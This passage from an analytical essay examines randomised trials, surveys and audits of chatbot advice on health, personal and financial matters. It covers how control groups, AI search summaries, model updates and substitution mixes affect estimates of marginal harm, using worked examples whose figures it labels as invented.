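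About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, and more than 60% said so even when it was about something consequential or hard to reverse. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, because GPT-4o gave tips about hobbies without being asked.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Just after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, it was 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). One unit on such a score is usually about one standard deviation, so the follow-up null result is much more precise than those of the trials comparing chatbots with search. Any lasting advantage of advice over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny.

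Luettgau and colleagues describe the first result in their abstract as a temporary reduction in well-being. But in their discussion they write that both kinds of conversation gave people a temporary boost, which would mean that those who got advice only gained less.

The control group talked to the same AI for the same length of time, so the trial isolates the effect of discussing a problem instead of a hobby. It can't show whether people are better off asking GPT-4o for advice than asking nobody. Suppose both chat groups stayed level over those weeks, while people who talked to nobody would have lost 0.10 points. The advice would then have helped by 0.10 compared with no help, but the trial would show no difference. The result would look the same if people who talked to nobody would have gained 0.10, although the advice would then have left users worse off than no help. A tenth group that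 only filled in the questionnaires would have allowed a comparison with no help.

Averages can also hide people who got worse. Around 6–8% of participants in each group deteriorated noticeably on short tests for depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between groups. If the nine groups were equally large, the control group had about 256 people, so its deterioration rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed an increase of up to 30 cases per thousand people.

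GPT-4o's advice rarely broke safety guidance. An automated filter checked every reply, and the researchers reviewed the flagged ones and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. Both figures exclude any harmful replies the filter missed. Because the filter replaced flagged replies before participants saw them, the trial provides little evidence about the effects of harmful chatbot advice. Advice that meets safety guidance can still be bad, for instance if it encourages someone to ask for a pay rise just before a round of redundancies.

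*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), another trial, from Google DeepMind, has a similar gap. Every group had an AI adviser, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one. The 992 participants discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Several changes in how they saw the AI came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it had personal information about them.

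### Donations with and without advice

The donation experiment included a group that received no advice. The researchers promised to split a real £97 lottery prize between the winner and a malaria charity as the winner had chosen. About 150 of the 572 participants acted as the human advisers.

| Advice | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
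| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the paper's title states too confidently that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. People who consulted ChatGPT gave £4.60 less than those without advice, and the intervals in the table imply a range from about £10 less to £1 more, so the data are compatible with ChatGPT reducing donations by a third. The data are also about 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT has no effect as under the researchers' assumptions about what an effect would look like, which is weak evidence for no effect. People in the two advice groups also named a provisional amount before their chat, while the others decided straight away, so the groups differed in more than the advice.

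Participants rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher than that of the human advice, but this didn't lead to a detectable difference in donations. This may be because the advisers recommended similar amounts. When ChatGPT suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it apparently adapted to the person it was advising.

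The 75.6% in the AI Security Institute's trial may include people who truthfully said they followed the advice but had already intended to do what it recommended. Advice that matches what someone already intended does no marginal harm, however bad it is, unless it stops them from changing their mind or asking someone else.

### Who follows advice and who checks it

Wrong advice does harm mainly when somebody acts on it, so two sources with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 297 people from several countries about where they had looked for health information online in the past year. For each source, respondents said whether they had followed the advice and whether they had checked it elsewhere.

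| Source | Users | Followed the advice | Cross-checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 63.2% | 49.5% |
| Health websites | 203 | 65.0% | 31.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 58.3% | 22.6% |
| Social media | 119 | 50.0% | 36.4% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 48.4% | 19.4% |

Of the five sources, people followed advice from chatbots least often and also checked it least often. Only 63 people got advice from chatbots, so the share who followed it could be anywhere from about 36% to 61%. That range includes the figure for forums and comes close to the figure for search engines. The difference in checking between chatbots and search engines is too large to be due to chance alone.

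The difference in checking could still have a harmless explanation. Yun and Bickmore asked about the whole year, so someone who searched fifty times and tried a chatbot twice had far more chances to check a search result. People also used chatbots less for symptoms and medication, where checking matters most. The respondents were online survey workers, who are probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

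Even if the survey's figures are accurate, they don't show whether errors from search engines or chatbots lead to more wrong actions, because that depends on how often checking catches an error. If it never does, people act on about 630 of every 1,000 wrong answers from search engines and 480 from chatbots. If it always does, and people who check are as likely as others to act on answers that pass the check, the numbers fall to about 320 for search engines and 390 for chatbots. Chatbots become the worse source once checking catches more than roughly two-thirds of errors. The survey didn't measure this rate. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened ordinary websites to check a chatbot's answers were no more accurate than those who didn't.

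## How the trials differ, and search engines that now answer with AI

The table lists the main randomised comparisons of people using AI advice with people using something else. A plus sign means more errors with the AI than with the baseline.

| Study | Baseline | Task | AI | People | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Usual sources | Medical vignettes | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 1,298 | Naming a condition; level of care | +13 points; about 0 |
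| Kopka and colleagues | No help; the Ada app | Medical vignettes | ChatGPT | 600 | Level of care | About 0 against no help; 12 points less improvement than Ada |
| Simmich and colleagues | Google | Finding health services | Copilot | 97 | Correct items found | No clear difference |
| Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues | Search engines | Political facts | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | 1,147 | Change in beliefs | No clear difference |
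| Taylor and Richey | Google; no help | Crime rates, vaccine safety | ChatGPT | Two national samples | Knowledge | Similar to Google; better than no help |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Search engine | Choosing a car | GPT-3.5 | 90 | Right car | About −3 points on routine choices; +46 on a hard one |
| Gosciak and colleagues | No help | Food stamp rules | Prepared suggestions | 125 | Right answer | −8 to −27 points |
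| Marcoccia and colleagues | No help | Details in films | A model that was nearly always wrong | 3,132 in five experiments | Right answer | 18 points fewer right answers in one experiment |
| Damm and colleagues | Search engine; no source | Investing | A chatbot | 374 | Buying a fund | More people bought one |
| Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues | Chat about hobbies with the same AI | Personal problems | GPT-4o | 2,302 | Well-being weeks later | No clear difference |

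Comparing two rows rarely explains why their results disagree, because no two of these trials differ in only one respect. Gosciak and colleagues found large gains among experienced caseworkers who had no other help and saw a suggestion beside each question. Bean and colleagues found a loss among members of the public, who had to describe the case to a chatbot themselves and were compared with people who could search the web. The two trials differed in their baseline, users, task and way of delivering the advice.

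Comparisons within a single trial are more informative. In the Oxford trial, the conclusion depends on which outcome is measured, and in Taylor and Richey's experiments, it depends on which baseline is used. The result of the car experiment depends on how many awkward vehicles it includes. The caseworkers' gain more than tripled as the suggestions became more accurate.

Differences between users are harder to isolate. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One said that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed with it after six months of practice. Two trials with identical tasks could therefore produce different results if only one recruited daily chatbot users.

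Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations affect how they use it. Someone who expects it to be right may check less. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat this effect as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. It belongs in an estimate of harm, but it makes trials from different years harder to compare.

### When the search arm gets AI answers

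Levine and Mehrotra's participants had no AI summaries when they searched the web in April 2019. Search pages now often open with one, such as Google's AI Overviews. A person assigned to the search baseline may read only that summary, and so receive AI advice. When AI reaches the baseline arm, this is called contamination.

Suppose AI advice is wrong in 20% of cases and search without AI in 30%. If 40% of the search arm rely on an AI summary that is as accurate as the chatbot, the error rate in that arm is

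0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%

The measured gap is 6 percentage points, although the gap between AI and plain search is 10. In general, if a share s of the search arm relies on equally accurate AI,

Measured gap = (1 − s) × gap between AI and plain search

Contamination makes harm look smaller in the same way. If AI is wrong in 40% of cases, the search arm's error rate rises from 30% to 34%, and the trial measures 60 extra errors per thousand people instead of 100. The trial would also need almost three times as many people to detect the smaller difference.

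The gap doesn't always shrink, because summaries and chatbots may differ in quality. If the chatbot's error rate is again 20%, a summary that is wrong in 35% of cases would raise the search arm's error rate to 32%. The gap would widen to 12 points, and the chatbot would look better because the search page had become worse.

It is uncertain how many people rely on the summaries. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) watched 27 people look up health questions while thinking aloud. Participants often skipped the AI Overviews for the ordinary results. But the sessions took place in the summer and autumn of 2024, when the summaries were new, and the researchers asked participants whether they trusted what they saw. People searching alone may be less careful. Google introduced AI Overviews while the study was under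 way, which the researchers had not expected, so a baseline can change even during data collection.

This problem probably had little effect on the Oxford trial. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, when, they write, AI summaries were in limited use. They also asked participants how much they had relied on each source. If you picked one GPT-4o user and one control at random, the GPT-4o user would report relying more on a language model about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure would be 50% if the two arms had relied on language models equally and 100% if every GPT-4o user had relied on them more than every control. Reliance therefore differed considerably between the arms but still overlapped, perhaps because some chatbot users mostly trusted their own knowledge.

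Search groups in later trials are more exposed to AI text in their results. In the 2025 Huazhong trial, the search group was told not to use AI chatbots, but that rule alone doesn't remove AI text from a results page.

Whether AI summaries belong in the baseline depends on the question. Someone deciding today between a chatbot and Google will see Google with its summaries, so a trial of that choice should include them. A government asking whether AI as a whole has made advice better or worse needs a baseline without them. A trial with three arms can answer both questions. In the first example, ordinary search has an error rate of 30%, search with summaries 26% and the chatbot 20%. Adding summaries to search prevents 40 errors per thousand people, and switching from that to the chatbot prevents another 60.

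### Keeping AI out, and what it costs

Blocking the summaries is the most direct remedy. A browser extension can hide them and leave the links, but it can't remove web pages that AI has written. Blocking also makes the search page less like the one people use at home, and people who normally search on a phone may have to switch to a computer.

Another option is to restrict the control group to older material. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) discuss control groups limited to "2023 level online resources" in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They warn that AI in search engines and AI-written web content make a control group less "clean", and suggest that researchers may want to block some search engines or websites.

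This restriction is riskier for everyday advice than for laboratory methods, because rules and prices change. A web page from 2023 would give outdated capital gains tax rates, because they changed in October 2024. Suppose one question in ten depends on something that has changed since 2023, and everyone limited to old pages gets it wrong. If they also get 30% of the other questions wrong, their overall error rate is 37%. An up-to-date chatbot with a 20% error rate would then appear 17 points better than search. If people using current pages got 30% of all questions wrong, the chatbot's real advantage would be 10 points.

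Participants may also break the rules. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't obtain the drug. Others suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, or offering an "amnesty" after the trial so that people could admit to using AI and still be paid. Using a restricted laptop in a supervised room gives more control than asking participants to follow the rules, but it poorly reflects how someone would look up a rash at home.

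Paying participants a bonus for correct answers creates a similar trade-off. It can make them care about an invented case as they would about a real illness, but McCaslin and colleagues note that it also gives the control group a reason to use forbidden tools.

Logging which pages and summaries appear interferes least with the search, because researchers can leave the summaries in place. But participants have to share their browsing, and being watched may make them more careful. Researchers also can't tell from a log whether someone read a summary or scrolled past it, as many people in the interview study did.

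It is tempting to use the log to drop everyone who saw a summary, but that would undo the random assignment. Search engines might show summaries mainly for easy questions, leaving a search arm with harder ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines published in May 2026, recommends keeping everyone in their assigned arm for the main result. Researchers can then estimate the effect of actually using AI as a secondary result. In its simplest form, that calculation is

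Effect of using AI = difference in error rates ÷ difference in AI use

In the example, the error rate is 6 points lower in the chatbot arm than in the search arm. Everyone in the chatbot arm relies on AI, compared with 40% of the search arm, a difference of 0.6. Dividing −6 by 0.6 gives a gap of −10 points between AI and plain search.

The correction works because the example assumes that the summary and the chatbot are equally accurate. If the summary is wrong 25% of the time, the search arm's error rate is 28% and the measured gap is 8 points. The correction then gives about 13 points, although the true gap is still 10. Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected difference first and test the summaries' accuracy separately.

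Researchers can avoid much of this interference by studying features that are released gradually. If a search company adds AI summaries in some areas before others for technical reasons, researchers can compare people's decisions across those areas. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that gradual releases were underused. Studying them would preserve people's normal habits, but the company may be the only one with the data, and the areas could differ in other ways.

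### Old models and new ones

The Oxford trial, published in 2026, tested models from 2024, and newer systems do far better on their own. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who had reference materials. On the study's more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

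In that test, the system could ask questions and order medical tests. A person at home can't order a blood test, may answer a question wrongly and still has to decide what to do with the advice. The result shows that AI diagnosis has improved a great deal, but it doesn't measure how often members of the public make the right decision when they use it.

The Oxford results give a reason to doubt that the whole improvement reaches users. Tested alone, GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points at choosing the level of care, but the decisions of people using either model didn't differ detectably from the control group's. Command R+ scored lowest of the three models at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of its chats with users, compared with 67% for Llama 3 and 66% for GPT-4o. The differences between chats may be due to chance, and three models are too few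 to establish a rule, but models that scored higher when tested alone did not reliably lead users to better decisions.

The caseworker experiment allows a rough estimate of how much gets through. On the questions used for the break-even point, caseworkers were right 73% of the time with a right suggestion and about 18.5% with a wrong one. If those rates stayed the same, raising the AI's accuracy by 10 points would raise the users' accuracy by

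10 × (0.73 − 0.185) ≈ 5.5 points

The rates may change with newer chatbots. One that asks better questions and gives one clear recommendation could help people use more of its right answers. If it is also more convincing when it is wrong, people may catch fewer of its mistakes. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance because newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but they add that it is unclear whether those gains would reach real users. Because of that uncertainty, the results are not a firm lower bound on how well people would do with newer models.

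A 2024 trial compares that year's chatbots with a baseline of that year's search engines, and both have since changed. If better models improve chatbots and AI search summaries equally, people may make fewer errors with either while the difference between them stays the same.

Repeating a trial is much more expensive than rerunning a benchmark. A developer can put the same exam questions to a new model in an afternoon, but a trial needs new participants because the old ones have already seen the cases. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people's skill with AI changes within months, so a repeat with a new model would differ in the participants' skill as well as the model.

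A model can even change during a trial. One interviewee planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Suppose half the chatbot arm uses a version that leads to errors in 30% of cases, and the other half uses an updated version that leads to errors in 20%. The trial would report an error rate of 25%, which is not the rate for either version. The comparison with search could still be fair if both arms ran over the same dates, but nobody could repeat it with the same chatbot.

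### When the control group also has a chatbot

Some newer trials compare one chatbot with another. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by asking about their situation, explaining what to expect and suggesting questions for the doctor. The control group used a chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with minimal instructions.

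After the chat, users of the specialised chatbot reported feeling prepared in 73.8% of their responses, compared with 57.0% in the control group. Doctors who didn't know which chatbot they were reviewing also judged the specialised chatbot's preparation more comprehensive, and rated both chatbots highly for medical safety. But the trial had no search arm, so it can't show whether either chatbot prepares people better than half an hour on a health website. The control chatbot also had instructions not to give medical advice or diagnoses, which may make it less useful than a chatbot people would choose for themselves.

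The trial's headline figure is 5,960 randomly assigned adults, but only 1,656 started using a chatbot and 802 remained in the analysis. Of those who started, the researchers kept 50% in the specialised chatbot group and 42% in the control group, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. They excluded many people because their conversations contained no health topic, and the assigned chatbot could have influenced whether people raised one. The two groups analysed may therefore differ in more than the chatbot they used.

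A trial in Pakistan addresses the problems found in Oxford. It began in July 2026, and its registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, lists a planned enrollment of 220 people. Both groups can use GPT-4o alongside their usual sources. In one group, GPT-4o must ask questions before giving advice, then list possible conditions with their likelihood and recommend a level of care. The control group gets the standard version.

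Letting people combine tools is realistic, since the participants in Wardle and colleagues' interviews also moved between chatbots and search. The trial could show whether a better interface helps, but not whether people would do better without a chatbot. It also uses a model from 2024 and is not due to finish until July 2027.

The Lahore researchers plan to use a browser extension to disable AI summaries in the control group's searches. The entry doesn't mention the extension for the other group. If that group keeps the summaries, any difference between the groups could come from the new interface or the summaries.

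Comparing chatbots with each other is useful to a developer, but an improved chatbot can still cause more harm than search. If users make errors in 25% of cases with plain search, 35% with a standard chatbot and 28% with an improved one, a trial of the two chatbots would show a drop of 7 percentage points, even though the improved version's error rate is still 3 points higher than that of search.

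Researchers also can't safely fill the gap by adding results from separate trials. Suppose the Lahore interface reduced errors in naming conditions by 13 points, the amount by which the Oxford chatbot users trailed their controls. That wouldn't show that the new interface performed as well as search, because the Lahore participants can also use the web and may differ from the British participants in their knowledge and habits.

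Participants for control groups without AI may become harder to recruit. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, which is about AI and productivity, argues that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. One alternative it describes is to compare people using one model with people using the next. In studies of advice, this would bring back the ratchet problem, in which each chatbot looks acceptable compared with the last one while errors accumulate.

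### What the 2026 guidelines would change

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers justify the control condition and name it in the title. If the control group uses a standard chatbot, including "compared with a standard chatbot" in the title would make readers less likely to mistake the trial for a comparison with search.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also define the population by its knowledge of the subject and its experience with AI, and measure both before assigning anyone to an arm. Matching a sample to the country's age and sex profile, as the Oxford team did, isn't enough. The team recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The guidelines give Prolific as an example of a source whose users may be unusually comfortable with technology. That could help people in both arms,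 so its effect on the difference between the arms is hard to predict.

For the AI arm, researchers should use a fixed model version where possible and record the version, instructions and settings. If the trial compares AI with search, they should also record the search engine, the date and whether AI summaries appeared. Saving the results pages would let later researchers check whether a wrong decision came from a link or a summary.

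It is important to record what participants in both arms actually used. The guidelines suggest defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned AI for more than 80% of tasks, and checking it through activity logs or screen recordings. They also call for measuring harms the same way in every arm. A trial that counted invented phone numbers only among chatbot users would miss the wrong numbers that search users copied from old web pages.

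Some of the guidelines' advice fits these trials less well. The guidelines recommend identical interfaces apart from the AI, so that a better layout isn't mistaken for better advice. But a list of links and a conversation are inherently different, and giving both the same layout would remove part of what people choose between. The guidelines also set a stricter standard of statistical evidence for new claims, which would require about 70% more people for the same chance of detecting an effect. That is a lot to ask in this field, where the trials that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants.

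The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better trials. Their template for reporting a result is still useful because it requires a single claim to state the population, task, AI, outcome, baseline and dates. For the Oxford trial, the claim might be, "Among UK adults recruited online in autumn 2024 and given written medical cases, assignment to one of three chatbots raised the error rate for naming a relevant condition by about 13 percentage points compared with using their usual sources."

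## From error rates to harm

To estimate harm from a difference in error rates, researchers need to know how serious each error is, whether people act on it, and what chatbot users would otherwise have done. The Oxford trial partly addresses the last question, because participants in its control arm used their usual sources. But those participants represented UK adults in general, and people who choose to ask a chatbot may have different alternatives.

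If researchers sort errors into minor and serious ones, and count each serious error as w minor ones, the calculation is

Marginal harm = (minor errors with AI − minor errors without) + w × (serious errors with AI − serious errors without)

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom. Without it, 600 would have searched the web, 100 would have asked a forum, 250 would have done nothing and 50 would have seen a professional. Each option leads some people to a wrong decision.

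| Option | Error rate | Serious-error rate | The chatbot does more harm than this option if a serious error counts as more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 20% | 4% | |
| Search | 22% | 2% | 2 minor errors |
| Forum | 30% | 4% | (never) |
| Nothing | 35% | 3% | 16 minor errors |
| Professional | 8% | 0.5% | (always) |

With the chatbot, the 1,000 people make 200 errors, 40 of them serious. Without it, they would have made

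600 × 22% + 100 × 30% + 250 × 35% + 50 × 8% = 253.5 errors

of which 23.75 would have been serious. The chatbot therefore prevents 69.75 minor errors and adds 16.25 serious ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 4.3, so the chatbot does more harm overall if a serious error counts for more than about 4.3 minor ones.

If a minor error is an unnecessary GP appointment and a serious one is an untreated brain haemorrhage, almost anyone would count the serious error as far more than 4.3 times as bad. The chatbot would then do more harm than the alternatives, even though it causes 53.5 fewer errors.

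The example counts wrong decisions, so it already allows for people who ignore bad advice. If the percentages described wrong answers instead, the result would also depend on how often people follow each source. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people reported following chatbots' advice less often than advice from search engines or forums. Suppose people act on 50% of the chatbot's wrong answers, on 60% of those from search, forums and professionals, and on all of their own wrong guesses. The break-even weight then rises from 4.3 to about 33. But this calculation treats everyone who ignores a wrong answer as safe, though some will make their own mistakes. Measuring decisions directly is therefore better than multiplying the rate of wrong answers by the rate at which people follow advice.

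The example also assumes that the chatbot is equally reliable for everyone. People who would have seen a professional probably have more worrying symptoms, so a chatbot has more chances to make a serious mistake with them. If its serious-error rate for those 50 people were 12% instead of 4%, and the total number of errors stayed the same, the break-even weight would fall to 3.6.

### Audits that grade severity

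Trials are often too small to measure serious errors separately, so much of the evidence on severity comes from audits, in which experts grade the answers without any member of the public using them.

The most detailed benchmark is NOHARM, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It contains 100 cases modelled on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants with changed details that shouldn't affect the advice. Twenty-nine doctors, 23 of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, with three doctors rating each action. Recommending a harmful action or omitting an appropriate one counts as an error. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

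In the latest version, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical tools that look up clinical sources before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A patient who might notice an absurd recommendation is still unlikely to notice that a test is missing from an otherwise sensible list.

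These rates, which reach up to a quarter, show how often severe harm could result if somebody followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real events, and add that their automated marking often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. The cases were also difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the descriptions contained medical details that a patient might leave out. The variants add fairly little information because they repeat the same 100 cases, so the highest rate is uncertain by roughly 6 to 8 percentage points either way.

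NOHARM includes doing nothing as a kind of baseline. This had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the systems. But a person without a chatbot doesn't necessarily do nothing, and the patients in these cases had already seen a doctor, so the 37% is a poor estimate of how often the public would make a serious mistake without help.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US doctors, who each wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The doctors wrote higher-scoring plans when they had access to AI, but they left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions, much as the Oxford participants failed to use correct answers. This trial measures what AI adds for doctors with ordinary reference sources, which may differ greatly from what it adds for patients.

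To combine errors into one score, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. If a serious error in the invented example counted as 8 minor ones, the chatbot would do more harm than the alternatives by the equivalent of about 60 minor errors. If it counted as 24, the difference would be about 320. But Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of the AI systems stayed stable around them, and did not derive them from patient outcomes, so we can't use them to tell whether a serious error does more harm than 4.3 minor ones.

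A second audit, led by Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, covered topics where misinformation is common. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the team asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead lay people to ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

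The 19.6% is a share of all answers. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* describes it as a fifth of the wrong answers, which would make the share of all answers about half as large. Cha also quotes Tiller as saying that such an answer would probably harm somebody "if they were to follow the advice", but the audit did not test whether anyone would follow it.

Tiller's team wrote its questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. One question was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes that raw milk has some. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, so a different mix of questions would also have changed the total.

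*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) used more ordinary questions, 222 of them from patients on primary care topics. Doctors judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama 3. An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), gives examples from an audit of the same four chatbot brands, including advice to give infants water and an answer about miscarriage that omitted emergency precautions.

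Audits like these can identify the mistakes chatbots make and the topics that need better safeguards, but they can't establish marginal harm to the public, because nobody measured how often people who typed the same questions into a search engine would find equally bad advice. The three audits also use different definitions for their most serious category, so the gap between 5% and 24.6% isn't evidence of a difference in safety between the chatbots they tested.

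### What chatbot users would otherwise have done

The numbers 600, 100, 250 and 50 in the example are a substitution mix, the shares of AI users who would otherwise have searched, asked a forum, done nothing or seen a professional. Surveys usually record which sources people use, not which ones they would have used without AI. In an early 2026 poll of 1,343 US adults, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 80% had sought health advice from a professional in the past year, 68% from a search engine and 32% from AI. These shares total 180% because people use several sources. Someone who used both a chatbot and a search engine may have used them for different complaints, or searched to check the chatbot's answer.

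In February 2024, Mendel, Singh and colleagues asked 281 Americans who used both search engines and language models for health questions where they went first (*Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, 2025). Search came first for 62% and a language model for 14%, and most of the others contacted a doctor. Among those who didn't start with a language model, about 72% started with search and 23% with a doctor or an emergency department.

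Suppose chatbot users would otherwise have followed this pattern, and the remaining 5% would have asked a forum. With the error rates from the invented example, 1,000 people would make about 192 errors without the chatbot, 18 of them serious. With the chatbot, they would again make 200 errors, 40 of them serious. The chatbot would now do more harm even if a serious error counted no more than a minor one. The error rates are the same as before, but in this mix, more people would have seen a professional without the chatbot, and everyone would have done something.

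This mix is doubtful too. It should describe what the 39 people who went to a language model first would have done without one, and they may have gone to it because they had no doctor to ask. The reported first choices also don't include doing nothing. The participants came from Prolific, so they may be unusually comfortable with technology.

The mix also changes quickly. In a May 2026 poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Newer users may have different alternatives from people who already asked chatbots about their health in 2024.

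In one survey, West Health-Gallup asked people directly whether, because of what AI told them, they did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" (*Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of recent users said yes in late 2025. If 140 of the 1,000 people in the example would have seen a professional, with the extra 90 coming from those who would have searched, the break-even weight falls from 4.3 to 3.3.

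However, the 14% is a share of people, while the example requires a share of questions. Someone who asks ten questions in a month and skips one appointment has replaced a professional only once. Respondents also have to guess what they would have done. The survey's national estimate of 14 million people looks too high. Raynes and Maese report that a quarter of US adults have used AI for health information, and 14% of that group would be about 9 million.

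Researchers who use traffic data don't have to ask people what they would have done. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 advice forums, including ones for medical, legal and money questions, with 90 hobby forums. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

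This suggests that few people had stopped posting questions, but it doesn't show what share of chatbot users would otherwise have asked a forum. ChatGPT was new, and Ibrahim and Zaki counted only posts. Far more people in these communities read old threads than post new ones, and a reader who switched to ChatGPT would not have changed the count.

Evidence on searches is mixed. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked desktop browsing in 45,386 US households. Between 20 and 30 weeks after households started using ChatGPT, their weekly searches had fallen by about 39% compared with households that adopted it later. But households chose when to start, and whatever made them start may also have changed how much they searched.

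A second comparison avoids this problem because OpenAI set the date of the change. On February 5, 2025, it made ChatGPT's web search available to users without an account. Affected households used ChatGPT more afterwards, but Shi and colleagues detected no overall change in their use of ordinary search engines, although searches fell by 36% in households that had previously searched little.

Neither result gives the share of chatbot questions that replace a search, which would require dividing the fall in searches by the rise in chatbot questions. If a household makes 4 fewer searches a week and asks a chatbot 10 more questions, at most 40% of those questions replaced a search, assuming that each replaced no more than one. The data also cover all topics, and people may be slower to give up searching when they are worried about their health.

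### When the alternative was no help

People who would otherwise have no help could gain the most from a chatbot, because they have only their own judgement to rely on. In the survey by Raynes and Maese, 14% of recent users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they couldn't get to see a provider. The share citing cost was 32% in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more.

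But a person who can't see a doctor can still use a search engine, so the share who would have had no help is probably smaller than the share who face such barriers. These surveys don't separate the two groups.

OpenAI's figures are similarly ambiguous. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. A clinic open nine to five on weekdays is closed for about 64% of most people's waking hours. The figure is therefore close to what we would expect if people asked health questions evenly across their waking hours, and it doesn't show that most of them were looking for a doctor and couldn't find one.

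In the invented example, the chatbot reduces total errors from 87.5 to 50 among the 250 people who would otherwise have done nothing, but increases serious errors from 7.5 to 10. Most of those whose decision changes are better off. Those who are worse off include people who would rightly have worried about a symptom if the chatbot had not reassured them. On these figures, the chatbot helps the group as a whole unless a serious error counts for more than 16 minor ones.

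The same chatbot could therefore help someone who can't afford a doctor and harm someone who cancels an appointment because of it. Its average effect on these users would change with the price of seeing a doctor, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

Health literacy may matter as much as money. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 Americans aged 50 and over. Of those with inadequate health literacy, 79% had used ChatGPT for medical information, compared with 60% of the others. People who struggle with medical information probably make more mistakes without help, so they have more to gain from correct advice, but they may also be less able to recognise when advice is wrong. The survey was online, and 93% of the whole sample also relied on health professionals, which means few respondents had no other help.

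### Delayed care and needless alarm

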